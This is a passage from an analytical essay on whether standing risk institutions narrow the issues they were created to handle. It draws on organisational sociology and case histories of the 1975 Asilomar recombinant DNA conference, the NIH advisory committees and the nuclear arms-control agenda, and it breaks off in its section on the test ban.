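# Do institutions keep risk issues alive by narrowing them? Nuclear weapons, genetic engineering, climate, asteroids and AI

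## How an institution can change the issue it was created to handle

Governments often respond to a frightening new danger by setting up a standing body, meaning a permanent institution such as a treaty regime, an agency or a scientific panel. It starts work while the danger is in the news and usually continues after the news has moved on. Nuclear weapons, genetic engineering, climate change and asteroid impacts have all led to standing bodies, and artificial intelligence has begun to do the same. Britain, for example, founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

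In most of these fields, the people who first raised the alarm used a catastrophic framing, presenting the issue chiefly as a threat of mass death, the collapse of civilisation or human extinction. The daily work of the standing bodies looks much more modest. Their staff count and inspect things, write guidelines and hold meetings. Critics say these bodies survive by narrowing, that is, by reducing the harms, causes or remedies they treat as their business. Eventually, the critics argue, only the part that officials can measure and sponsors will fund is left, and nobody is responsible for the danger that first frightened people. Defenders answer that nothing gets done about a fear until it becomes somebody's regular work, and that a body with staff and expertise can raise the alarm again when necessary.

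### Attention fades and the office stays

Both accounts start from the same observation about public attention. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) described a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". In the pre-problem stage, some experts worry about a bad condition but the public does not. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which also becomes euphorically confident that society can soon solve the problem. In the third stage, people realise how much money a solution would take and what those who benefit from the arrangements behind the problem would have to give up. In the fourth, interest declines because some people feel discouraged, threatened or bored, and because another issue is usually arriving. In the last stage, the issue gets little attention for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest.

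Downs thought the institutions and programmes created during the excitement "almost always persist" after public attention fades, so an issue that has been through the cycle gets more attention and effort on average than one the public has never discovered. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the Johnson administration set up in the 1960s for its War on Poverty and which was still running when he wrote. The Community Services Administration replaced it in 1975, and Congress abolished that agency in 1981. But some of the office's programmes, such as the preschool programme Head Start, had by then moved to other departments and continue today.

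That untidy history is fairly typical. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) classifies 2,071 changes to US federal organisations between March 1933 and July 1982. It distinguishes three outcomes for an organisation after the first surge of interest has passed: maintenance with the same task, termination without a replacement, and succession, in which one or more new organisations take over similar problems or clients. After a burst of new organisations, succession usually followed. In commerce, where the New Deal had created many organisations, successions made up 38 percent of all changes in the 1930s and 76 percent in the 1940s.

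Peters and Hogwood also found more organisational activity after a field's peak decade than before it, by 66 percent on average across the five fields where they could compare. That figure is somewhat inflated because their first "decade" covers less than seven years and their last covers twelve and a half. In transportation, the 22 events after the peak come to fewer per year than the 20 events of the 1950s. In defence and welfare, activity is still higher after the peak when the periods are adjusted for length, so Downs looks roughly right that governments do not return to their old indifference.

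His cycle was about American domestic issues, and whether it carries over to catastrophic risks is a fair question. Downs thought an issue was likely to go through the cycle if most people did not suffer from it, if the arrangements behind it benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if it had nothing intrinsically exciting about it. A catastrophe that has not happened fits this description rather too well. Nobody is suffering from it yet, the technology behind it usually pays somebody, and between near misses there is nothing to film. (Asteroids are a partial exception, since no industry profits from them.)

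But an office's survival is weak evidence that its issue has survived. Peters and Hogwood cite the Army Corps of Engineers, which greatly changed its orientation to the environment with no significant change to its organisational structure. An office can also keep its name and budget while the subject of its work shrinks, and counting offices would not reveal this.

### Routine, outsiders and lost aims

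Sociologists of organisations have three older ideas about what happens to a cause once an institution takes it up. They are easy to confuse because the processes they describe all produce the same kind of agency, one that looks dull from outside.

Routinization is the turning of an urgent cause into regular procedures, posts and budgets. The idea comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, who started from charismatic authority, in which followers obey a leader because they believe the leader is inspired. Such authority is hard to sustain because followers need incomes and the leader needs a successor, so a movement that lasts acquires job titles and accounts. *Organizations*, an encyclopedia survey of the field by Blau, Perrow and colleagues, lists the traits of the bureaucracy that Weber saw spreading through modern life. These are specialised duties for trained experts, a hierarchy,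 consistent rules, impersonal conduct, secure careers, and an administrative staff whose job is to maintain the organisation itself. Weber thought this was the most efficient way to carry out complicated collective work. A fire brigade, for example, is thoroughly routinized but still puts out fires, so routinization need not change the problem an institution works on.

An organisation can co-opt only people or groups from outside it. Philip Selznick gave the term "co-optation" its modern meaning in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). Betz (1964), in *Philip Selznick*, quotes the definition: "absorbing new elements into the leadership or policy determining structure" of an organisation to avert threats to its stability or existence. Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal corporation that Congress created in 1933 to control floods, generate public power and make fertiliser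 in a poor region of the American South. The TVA had powerful opponents, above all private electricity companies, and needed local support, so its directors adopted a doctrine of working through "grass-roots" institutions.

Selznick found two different practices under that doctrine. In formal co-optation, the authority gave farmers' associations a public role in running its programmes. This spread the administrative work and suggested local consent, but the authority kept control of decisions. In informal co-optation, the authority shared real power without doing so publicly. It entrusted its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges and their extension services, which were close to the American Farm Bureau Federation, the lobby of the better-off farmers. Those interests then had a say in what the authority did. Blau and colleagues write that support on public power "had to be bought"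 by steering help to relatively well-to-do farmers and away from needy ones. Selznick also described how the authority's agricultural staff worked against other New Deal agencies, including the one that served poor tenants, and how the authority abandoned its early policy of keeping wide strips of public land around its reservoirs.

*Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the authority's early history, reads the episode differently from him, stressing conflicts within the New Deal, the politics of policy networks and "ruthless domination". If that is right, what looks like a bargain for survival may partly have been one side defeating the other, a distinction that matters when explaining why an institution changed. An institution can also influence the people it brings in. The chapter *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021) treats co-optation as a method by which leaders invite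 others to share power while trying to preserve entrenched power. For example, campaigners with seats on an advisory board may change an agency's policy, or they may just stop campaigning.

Goal displacement occurs when an organisation replaces its original aim with the means to that aim, or with its own survival. Robert Michels described the survival version in 1911, drawing on the history of German socialist parties and unions. He argued that a radical programme needs a strong organisation to carry it out, so leaders work to strengthen the organisation. A strong organisation attracts attack from conservative forces, so leaders also work to protect it. The surest protection is a programme that alarms nobody, and the party ends up with modest reforms and well-established officials. In 1940 Robert Merton added a version that does not require ambitious leaders. In Merton's account, bureaucracies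 drill officials in following rules so that the public gets consistent treatment, and officials come to value the rules for their own sake, even when a rule obstructs the purpose it once served.

Each of these processes leaves different evidence. Rules, posts and budget lines that are still directed at the founding aim indicate only routinization. Co-optation requires a group whose opposition threatened the institution or whose support it needed, a moment when that group gained a share in decisions, and a later change of policy in its favour. Goal displacement becomes visible when means and end conflict, and officials keep choosing the procedure or next year's grant over a course that would plainly do more for the original aim.

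An institution may also need a new aim because it has achieved its old one. Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio, and its volunteers raised money through the March of Dimes. The foundation paid for the work that led to Jonas Salk's vaccine, which proved effective in a huge field trial in 1954. It still had a national network of volunteers, but polio was about to disappear. David Sills studied those volunteers in a 1957 book and discussed the foundation's prospects in terms of goal succession, in which an organisation takes up a new aim after its old one. In 1958 the foundation turned to birth defects and arthritis. This differs greatly from Michels's account of socialists who became moderate, because the foundation had not abandoned polio patients to keep itself going, though the organisation's survival was at stake in both cases.

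Charles Perrow, writing in Blau and colleagues, points out that even "succession" depends on how one describes the goal. If the foundation's goal was to support research on disease, to preserve itself, or to keep its executives in prestigious positions, then only its means had changed. Perrow adds that many published examples of goal displacement have little to do with goals and instead involve inflexible or inefficient means, or a researcher holding the organisation to an unrealistic standard.

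The warning applies fairly strongly to risk bodies. If an agency's founders asked it to prevent laboratory accidents, a critic who takes its aim to be preventing human extinction will find goal displacement everywhere. So the critic has to establish the aim from the founding documents before looking at what happened next. For later aims, budgets, staffing and decisions are better evidence than mission statements. In a study of a general hospital, Perrow found that the official goals changed only gradually, while the operative goals, the ones visible in policy, shifted sharply from poor Jewish patients to middle-class patients of any religion, and from teaching towards research.

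### Why a count is useful and what it leaves out

Measuring an issue can also narrow it. A standing body can rarely observe the catastrophe it exists to prevent, so it uses a proxy measure, a countable quantity that stands in for the danger. Examples include missile launchers and tonnes of carbon dioxide. In AI, the usual proxy is a score on a model evaluation, a structured test of what an AI model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do.

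In *Commensuration as a Social Process*, Espeland and Stevens (1998) called the operation behind all such measures commensuration, meaning the comparison of different entities according to a common metric. *What's New with Numbers?* (Mennicken and Espeland 2019), a review of two decades of later research, divides it into classification, measurement and aggregation. People first have to negotiate a convention for what counts as one of the things in question. They then measure in standard units and combine the results into totals, ratios or rankings.

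Suppose two states have 1,000 nuclear launchers each. Their arsenals count as equal once somebody decides that a bomber on a runway and a missile in a submarine are each one launcher. This comparison leaves out how many warheads each missile carries, how quickly a crew can fire it, how reliable the warning systems are and whether either government is inclined to start a war. In exchange, negotiators get a ceiling they can write into a treaty, check by satellite and lower by a tenth, which nobody knows how to do for "the danger of nuclear war" itself.

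Mennicken and Espeland observe that aggregated measures often "take on a life of their own". People who had no part in making a total come to use it, and it looks precise even when it is not. A minister who reads it twenty years later may not know what it leaves out, as the people who set the counting rules did. Espeland and Stevens analyse commensuration, the measurement of different things on a common scale, as a form of power, and they draw attention to what is at stake when somebody calls a thing incommensurable. A campaigner who says that no number of nuclear weapons is acceptable is rejecting the common scale and the kind of bargain it makes possible.

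A proxy is useful as long as it rises and falls with the danger. This link can break when the danger shifts to something the proxy doesn't count, as when states limit launchers but put more warheads on each one. Officials may also start treating a better number as the goal, much as Merton described officials treating rules as ends in themselves.

### Organisations that did not settle down

Together, Weber and Michels suggest that every cause follows the same path, growing bureaucratic, oligarchic and tame. Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash disputed this in a 1966 paper on social movement organisations. *Now We Are Almost Fifty!* (Garner and Zald, 2012) traces the paper to an answer Ash (later Garner) wrote in a final examination for Zald's seminar. They argued that the outcome depends on conditions inside and around the organisation. An organisation may vanish, decline, grow, split or merge with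 another, and it may also become more radical or more democratic.

The survey by Blau and colleagues describes two organisations that responded differently to losing their cause. The Townsend organisation, which had campaigned for older Americans, was dying, and its leaders put survival first by accepting a change from political action to recreation. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union faced the same problem when national prohibition collapsed. It could have revived the broader welfare work of its earlier years, but it put the purity of its cause ahead of survival, stayed with temperance and dwindled. Oligarchy is not inevitable either. The International Typographical Union, a printers' union, kept a working two-party system among its members, which stopped any one group of officials from perpetuating itself.

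In the 1966 paper, Zald and Ash expected organisations with specific goals to be more likely to vanish after a success than those with broad ones, which is awkward for critics of standing bodies. A narrow aim can be achieved, and sponsors may then ask why they are still paying. If narrowing is a survival strategy, it is a risky one, at least where the narrow task has an end.

It is less clear how far this applies to government bodies. Zald and Ash wrote about organisations that depend on the commitment of their members. A treaty secretariat depends on contributions from states, and its staff cannot simply decide to become more radical. Zald and Ash's argument does refute the idea that organisations inevitably become more moderate, but it does not settle what happens when the sponsor is also the party whose conduct creates the risk.

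### Four claims to test

Every organisation leaves things out, usually as a division of labour. The polio foundation ignored tuberculosis for its first two decades, but it would be unfair to say that it narrowed medicine, since other charities and health departments were dealing with tuberculosis. Critics object when an institution leaves out a harm, cause or remedy that was once part of its work, or of the alarm that created it, and no other body with money and authority has taken it on. The problem is worse when politicians begin to treat what remains as the whole issue, because then nobody notices what is missing.

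With that distinction in place, the critics' thesis comes apart into four claims:

1. The issue narrowed.
2. The body's need to survive caused the narrowing.
3. What the body dropped mattered to the catastrophic risk.
4. A broader body could have lasted.

The full thesis needs all of them to be true, but some could be true while others are false. For example, an issue might well narrow for reasons unrelated to anyone's budget, and the narrowing could still do real harm.

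Records mostly show whether an institution narrowed its issue. If its spending and decisions still cover the harms, causes and remedies in its founding brief, or if another body has taken over the parts it dropped, that counts against the claim that the issue narrowed. A brief that was narrow from the start also counts against the claim that the institution changed the issue, although it may be good evidence that the founders had already narrowed it.

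The claim that institutions narrow their scope to survive can easily become circular, because any body that still exists has, by definition, done whatever let it exist. Perrow complains that many propositions about organisational survival are tautological for this sort of reason. To be useful, the claim has to predict that a threat to the body's money, mandate or political support comes first, and that the body then retreats from the subjects that provoked it. The claim fails if the scope was settled before there was an organisation to protect, if new scientific evidence had made the dropped danger look small, or if bodies with secure funding narrowed just as much. A government order is harder to classify. The body narrowed to survive if officials could have refused the order and it would then have closed, but if ministers simply wanted a different agency, the cause lies with the sponsor.

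To show that the omission mattered, critics have to explain how the dropped issue could lead to mass death or collapse, not just list worthy subjects that the institution no longer discusses. Their claim is much weaker if the dropped harms were serious but could never have become catastrophic, or if the narrow work that remained bears directly on the catastrophe. Defenders who say that a standing institution can raise the alarm again need a case in which one did so after learning new facts, despite some risk to its relationship with its sponsors. If an institution had such facts and kept quiet, that supports the critics.

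The last claim is about something that did not happen, so the evidence for it will always be indirect. The best available evidence is a comparison with a broader body that worked on the same risk, or a closely similar one, under sponsors who were about as patient. If broad bodies repeatedly failed to win funds, or broke up in disputes over their scope while narrow ones carried on, the critics are asking for something that was not a real option. One broad body that lasted for decades and got some work done would do a lot to support their case.

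## Genetic engineering after the 1975 Asilomar conference

Genetic engineering is a good first test of these claims because the narrowing happened early and was recorded on tape. The alarm was about recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms. In the early 1970s they usually copied it inside *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that commonly lives in the human gut.

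### How a wide argument became a question about laboratories

In June 1971 Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory telephoned Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist who planned to put DNA from the virus SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 could cause uncontrolled growth in hamster cells, and Pollack was worried about cancer in people. Berg dismissed the worry at first but gave up the experiment a few months later. In between, as the historian Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, recounts, Berg presented the plan at a summer school in Sicily, where about eighty people argued over it until midnight. The young Europeans wanted to talk about human engineering and the control of behaviour. Berg would have preferred to talk about health hazards and could hardly get a word in. (The story comes from a 1978 book by John Lear, who got some other details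 wrong.)

Over the next four years Berg's question became the official one. On 26 July 1974 *Science* printed a letter from Berg and ten colleagues, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to voluntarily hold off on two types of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would have joined DNA from animal viruses, some of them cancer-causing, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They feared that altered *E. coli* might spread the new DNA among people, animals and plants, but admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists universally observed the pause.

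The Berg letter also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, to set up an advisory committee that would evaluate the hazards, find ways to stop the molecules from spreading, and write guidelines. All three tasks concern accidents. NIH chartered the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) in October 1974, so this standing body had a narrow brief from the start.

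The conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, on the Californian coast. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, records 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the press. The organisers invited people who did or planned recombinant DNA research, people with special knowledge of its hazards, and people whom the session chairmen chose.

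One of those organisers, the virologist David Baltimore, excluded biological weapons from the discussion in his opening remarks. He called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" but said the meeting was not designed to deal with that question. The subject had come up because one of the conference's working groups had just written a paper in which it called military use perhaps the greatest hazard of all and urged an international treaty against it. The group wanted this in the conference's final declaration. Cobb, drawing on the historian Susan Wright's study of the tapes, writes that some participants at the last session repeatedly tried to insert a statement that certain experiments were too dangerous to perform under any circumstances. Baltimore explained that the organisers had deliberately left out the weapons passage because participants disagreed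 about whether this was a practical question or a philosophical one about freedom of inquiry.

Berg then proposed a compromise sentence saying that a class of experiments should not be done "irrespective of the type of containment available today". The published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), which the National Academy of Sciences approved on 20 May 1975, says that some experiments ought not to be done with "presently available containment facilities". The working group had objected to a purpose, but by May the objection was to inadequate equipment, which could in principle be improved.

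The organisers were aware of the weapons issue. Two days after that approval, Baltimore (1975) wrote to the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency to ask whether the Biological Weapons Convention, which had come into force in March, covered recombinant DNA. In the letter he gave a different reason for leaving weapons out at Asilomar, which was that the organisers were more concerned about the public health consequences of current research. In 1980 the convention's first review conference confirmed that it did cover recombinant DNA.

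The conference also dropped the alteration of human beings, more quietly. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign group GMWatch, wrote that the organisers excluded human genetic intervention and kept to "the means, not the ends". Ethical and legal concerns were one of the programme's five subject areas, so some critics go too far when they say the organisers kept ethics off the agenda altogether. But the summary statement contains nothing about changing people's genes. Outside the conference, recombinant DNA and the alteration of human beings were hard to separate. The history *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* traces public fears of a "biological revolution" to the 1960s, and quotes a 1975 *New York Times* report that linked recombinant DNA to "armies of obedient slaves".

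### What containment can hold

With the question of what genetic engineering should be used for set aside, the remaining problem was how to stop dangerous organisms from leaving the laboratory. Nobody could measure the danger, so Berg and colleagues proposed a four-level scheme for estimating it, choosing containment to match, and revising both as evidence came in.

| Level of risk | Typical experiment | Laboratory | Bacteria and carrier DNA |
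|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Existing types |
| Low | Copying DNA from cold-blooded vertebrates | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | Safest types available |
| Moderate | Copying DNA from animal viruses, or from mammals and birds | Gloves, filtered vacuum lines, air pressure below that outside | Types with a much reduced ability to multiply outside the laboratory |
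| High | Making an organism that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers, changes of clothes, treatment of air and waste | Rigorously tested types that can grow only in the laboratory |

DNA from mammals and birds ranked as riskier than DNA from fish because it seemed more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. The table did not cover the experiments that the statement deferred, which involved DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, toxin genes, or more than ten litres of any culture whose products might be harmful.

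Biological containment, the last column of the table, was the new idea. A bacterium that cannot live outside a flask is fairly safe even if a researcher forgets to close a cabinet and it escapes. NIH applied this idea in guidelines that its director, Donald Fredrickson, released on 23 June 1976 and the *Federal Register* printed on 7 July. They set four physical levels, P1 to P4, and three biological levels for *E. coli*, EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant K-12, a strain that had been grown in laboratories for decades and was already bad at colonising the gut. EK2 required that no more than one cell in 100 million survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 required animal tests to confirm this. The first approved EK2 strain, χ1776, could not build its cell wall without a chemical that the human gut does not supply.

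The NIH rules were stricter than the conference's, according to NIH's *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. At first they applied only to laboratories that NIH ran or funded. Other federal agencies later agreed to impose them on the researchers they funded, but the rules did not legally bind anyone working without federal money (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Private companies generally followed them anyway.

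Containment of this kind guards against accidents, such as a technician swallowing a droplet or a culture going down a drain. It does not stop a government from developing a hardy, infectious organism in a secure laboratory and then releasing it on purpose. Somebody who alters a human embryo could also meet every requirement in the table, because nothing dangerous leaves the room. The system also had no natural way to judge organisms intended for use in a field. The 1976 guidelines forbade deliberate release for the time being. When the RAC approved a first trial of altered bacteria on crops in 1983, activists sued over its environmental review, and a federal judge blocked the trial the next year.

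### Was the fear sound?

NIH paid for a direct test of the accident that had worried Pollack. Polyoma virus causes tumours in rodents and infects mice at very low doses, and an infected mouse produces antibodies that a blood test can detect. Wallace Rowe, Malcolm Martin and their colleagues at NIH inserted the virus's complete genome into carrier DNA and grew it in a weakened strain of *E. coli*. The carriers were plasmids, which are small rings of DNA inside bacteria, and a bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria. The team fed or injected mice with the live bacteria, the bacteriophage or the purified DNA, and looked for antibodies. The work required a maximum-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick, the army base that had once housed the American biological weapons programme.

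They published the results in two papers in *Science* in March 1979. None of the mice that swallowed or were injected with live bacteria carrying the viral DNA in plasmids became infected. When the researchers used an enzyme to cut the viral DNA back out of the plasmid, it could infect again, so the cloned genome still worked and its position inside the plasmid had prevented infection. However, bacteriophage carrying two copies of the genome end to end did infect some mice after injection, though far less efficiently than polyoma itself. A bacteriophage does not normally infect mammals, so cloning had created a new route of infection. Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon asked in *Nature* later that year whether such experiments had assessed all the risks.

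They had a point about scope, because the experiment covered one virus and a deliberately weakened host, and could not show what a toxin gene would do in a robust one. But other evidence came from a June 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, where specialists in gut infections broadly agreed that stray genes would not turn K-12 into an epidemic organism. Wright later argued that the meeting's public summary played down concerns about harm to individuals and about genes moving from K-12 into wilder strains.

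The rules loosened quickly. A first revision took effect in January 1979, two months before the polyoma papers appeared (although the researchers worked for NIH, so officials may have known the results already). In January 1980 NIH moved most work with K-12 to its lowest level of containment. In 1981 Baltimore and another biologist, Allan Campbell, proposed making the guidelines voluntary. The RAC refused but relaxed them again, and in 1982 NIH replaced the remaining bans with a requirement for special approval.

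Wright's book *Molecular Politics* (1994) attributes all this more to politics and money than to data. Much uncertainty remained in those years, and biologists, companies and governments all had reasons to want it settled in one direction. Stanford had applied for a patent on a key technique in November 1974, before Asilomar, and Berg was horrified to learn of it a few weeks before the conference. This is a persuasive account of why officials acted when they did, but it does not show that the original fear was correct. The microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall judge in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (2025) that the worries of 1975 were "greatly overstated". Precaution can explain only a little of the good record, because most such work has gone on under light containment for over forty years, and someone would probably have noticed if routine cloning in *E. coli*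 K-12 caused epidemics.

### The case for the narrow agenda and the case against it

Baltimore (2017), in *Asilomar*, still called the conference a landmark in the social responsibility of scientists. Berg wrote in 2008 that it had let geneticists "push research to its limits without endangering public health". Defenders add that the narrow agenda made agreement possible. James Watson and Joshua Lederberg opposed any declaration even on laboratory safety, and Watson heckled that nobody could measure the risks. If participants had also debated weapons treaties and human heredity in those four days, they might well have failed to agree on any rules.

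Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha (2015), in *CRISPR Democracy*, take Berg's sentence as evidence against him because, they argue, it assumes that scientists have a right to push research to its limits unless somebody can show a technical hazard. In their view, a profession gains control of a public question when its leaders reduce it to "the risks that scientists know best", so that everyone else has to defer to them. The philosopher Sheldon Krimsky, a former member of the RAC, described a similar change from social controversy to technical problem in *Genetic Alchemy* (1982). Senator Edward Kennedy also complained at the time that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private." The radical group Science for the People sent a document to Asilomar, but the organiser Sydney Brenner recalled that most people read it and threw it away.

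Wright goes further and supplies a motive, in an email that Biosafety Now published. The email calls Asilomar a political event, which its organisers designed to support an earlier decision that NIH would develop voluntary controls. Wright argues that they therefore had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses. The dates fit, since NIH had chartered the RAC four months before the conference. Many participants also feared that Congress would impose something harsher. But on this account scientists were protecting their freedom to do research, and there was hardly any institution yet whose survival was at stake. The threat of legislation did later lead NIH to add public members to the RAC, which looks rather like co-optation.

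Some of the omissions mattered more than others. Altering human embryos raises serious moral problems but, unlike biological weapons, offers no obvious way to cause mass death. The Soviet Union had begun a secret weapons programme using recombinant DNA, code-named FERMENT, even before the conference, and Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, writes that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. A paragraph in the conference's declaration would hardly have stopped them, since their government was about to break a treaty on biological weapons. The more damaging gap was in the treaty, which had no system of verification and, until 2006, no permanent staff. Biologists in 1975 might have campaigned for inspections, but few did once they had left weapons to the diplomats.

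### The questions that came back

Human heredity was the first issue to return, and the RAC initially dealt with it. After religious leaders wrote to President Carter in 1980 and a presidential commission reported in 1982, the committee took up human gene therapy. It reviewed proposed trials in public, and its members included ethicists and lawyers. This broader role lasted in some form for more than thirty years, which counts against the view that only narrow bodies survive. However, from 1985 the committee declined to consider changes that patients' children would inherit.

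In July 1996 NIH proposed to abolish the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), which it sponsored. After protests, it kept the committee but removed its power to approve trials (NIH, *Recombinant DNA Research*, 1996). In August 2018 NIH and the Food and Drug Administration proposed to limit the RAC's role further because their reviews overlapped (Mezher, *FDA, NIH Look to Streamline Oversight of Gene Therapies*, 2018). PRIM&R, an association for research ethics, agreed about the duplication but objected to shrinking a committee set up to consider unknown risks just as inheritable genetic changes were becoming possible. *Protect NIH's DNA Advisory Committee* (2018) defended the committee as a way of earning public trust through open, expert deliberation.

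That November the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a cheap and precise tool for cutting DNA. Baltimore and Berg had joined a call for restraint on inheritable editing in 2015. Baltimore chaired the Hong Kong summit where He Jiankui spoke, and said there that the scientific community had failed to regulate itself. Baltimore had helped organise Asilomar, so this was a serious admission if *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) is right that the conference's real legacy was self-regulation and not any particular rule. The RAC had no authority in China and could not have stopped the work. No international body had power over such work, and the World Health Organization set up an expert committee only after the announcement.

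In April 2019 NIH stopped the RAC's review of individual trials and renamed it the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee, or NExTRAC. NIH (2019) made a reasonable case that the reviews were duplicative, noting that the RAC had historically reviewed only about a fifth of trials in public and that just 1 percent met the criteria for review after 2016. The new committee had a broader brief, covering the science, safety and ethics of emerging biotechnologies, though it could only advise. It wrote reports on gene drives (genetic changes that spread themselves through a wild population), health data and public involvement in research, but none on inheritable editing of human genes.

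In December 2024 dozens of scientists warned of a new catastrophic risk from "mirror" bacteria. Most molecules in living cells have a left- or right-handed form, and a mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, but the scientists said that the immune systems of humans and many animals and plants might fail to recognise it. Mirror life was one of the main subjects in February 2025, when about 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 conference. This time the programme also included biological weapons, along with AI, the release of altered organisms and public involvement.

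The 2025 meeting came closest to testing the broad agenda that critics wanted in 1975, and it gives some support to both sides. Cobb, who took part, contrasts it with the first conference, which had "one limited aim" that a vote could settle. The 2025 participants could not agree on even one position paper per theme, so they published 27 "entreaties", each needing the support of about a tenth of those present. The entreaties on weapons and mirror life were among the more detailed, so the broad agenda did not prevent useful work on catastrophic risks. But important subjects were still left out, even though no agency's budget was at stake. Participants never debated human genetic engineering, gene drives or experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although the organisers had explicitly raised the last of these.

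NExTRAC was an obvious American forum to act on the entreaty about mirror life. In May 2025, three months after the anniversary, its members learned by email that NIH was closing it, according to a news report carried by the Center for Genetics and Society. The advocacy group Public Citizen's *Trump 2.0* dates the termination to June and cites a federal database that lists cost-cutting as the reason. The committee cost about $421,000 a year, including staff. It held its last meeting on 29 September. NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)* shows that the agency had filed a new two-year charter for it five days earlier.

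## Nuclear weapons: from disarmament to test bans and limits on launchers

The organisers of Asilomar settled on a narrow agenda before they had much of an institution to protect, whereas nuclear diplomacy began with a broad one. In 1946 governments discussed whether an international authority should run every dangerous nuclear plant in the world. By 1972 the two largest nuclear powers were agreeing on how many missile silos each could have. The agenda narrowed in stages, and for most of them it is fairly clear who gave up what and why.

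### Why strategists gave up on abolition

In 1945, many people thought the bomb had made the existing international system untenable. Robert Hutchins, president of the University of Chicago, called it the "good news of damnation" because he thought the threat of global destruction made a world society imperative (Wilson Quarterly, 1987).

The official American proposal was only slightly less ambitious. The financier Bernard Baruch presented it to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would own or manage all nuclear activities that could lead to weapons, and would license and inspect the rest. No state could veto the punishment of violators. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban the weapons,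 then destroy existing ones within three months and work out controls afterwards. The Soviet Union refused to admit inspectors while only the United States had the bomb, and the Americans wanted more than a promise before giving it up. The commission endorsed the Baruch Plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it never took effect.

In September 1961, John McCloy for the United States and Valerian Zorin for the Soviet Union agreed on principles for an even broader goal, "general and complete disarmament". States would disband their armed forces in stages, keeping only what they needed for internal order and a UN peace force, and would eliminate every nuclear, chemical and biological weapon. But McCloy wanted inspectors to check the forces a state still had as well as those it destroyed, and Zorin refused. Both sides presented draft treaties in Geneva the next year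 but reached no agreement.

By then a group of strategists had concluded that this was the wrong goal. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin described arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, to limit its scope and violence if it came, and to reduce the political and economic cost of preparing for it. None of these aims requires abolishing weapons or even reducing their number.

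Suppose two states each keep 100 bombers on open airfields, where a surprise attack could destroy nearly all of them. In a crisis, each has an incentive to strike first, if only because it fears the other is about to. Cutting both forces to 50 doesn't reduce that incentive, and might increase it by leaving fewer airfields to hit. Moving the bombs to submarines that nobody can find reduces it, even if the total number of bombs goes up, because neither side then gains much by striking first.

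Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar working in Britain, distinguished disarmament from arms control in *The Control of the Arms Race* (1961). He defined disarmament as the reduction or abolition of weapons, and arms control as international restraint in policy on their number, type, deployment or use. Bull doubted that abolition could last, since states would still know how to make bombs. He also thought arms races were a result of political conflict at least as much as a cause of it.

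Arms control therefore greatly narrowed the remedy but not the harm, which was still nuclear war and the number of people it would kill. There is little sign that an agency's need to survive produced the change. The United States founded its Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) in the same month as the McCloy–Zorin principles, after strategists had already worked on the theory for years. Some of them worked at institutes that depended on military contracts, which is a reason for suspicion, but disarmament talks had been failing for fifteen years for reasons unrelated to those contracts.

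The new approach took the subject away from the public. In 1946 Albert Einstein had wanted to carry the facts of atomic energy "to the village square". In *From Activism to Apathy*, the historian Boyer (1984) describes how nuclear strategy had become an arcane pursuit by the 1960s, practised by a small circle of civilian experts who used game theory and computer simulations and could always fall back on secret data. Some officials had already wanted a calmer public. A 1959 State Department and US Information Agency analysis warned that the film *On the Beach*, in which the last survivors of a nuclear war wait to die, might turn audiences towards "radical solutions" instead of "practical safeguarded disarmament measures".

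### The test ban and the quiet that followed

Fallout made nuclear testing a danger in everyday life. The American tests of 1954 spread radioactive ash over seven thousand square miles of the Pacific and sickened Japanese fishermen 85 miles from the site. In 1959 strontium-90, a radioactive by-product of the explosions, began to show up in wheat and milk. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) had started in 1957 by warning of a danger "unlike any danger that has ever existed", and it made testing its main target. Campaigners had therefore partly narrowed the issue before diplomats agreed on anything. They had practical reasons, since a test ban looked achievable and 77 percent of Americans in late 1959 wanted to continue the moratorium then in force.

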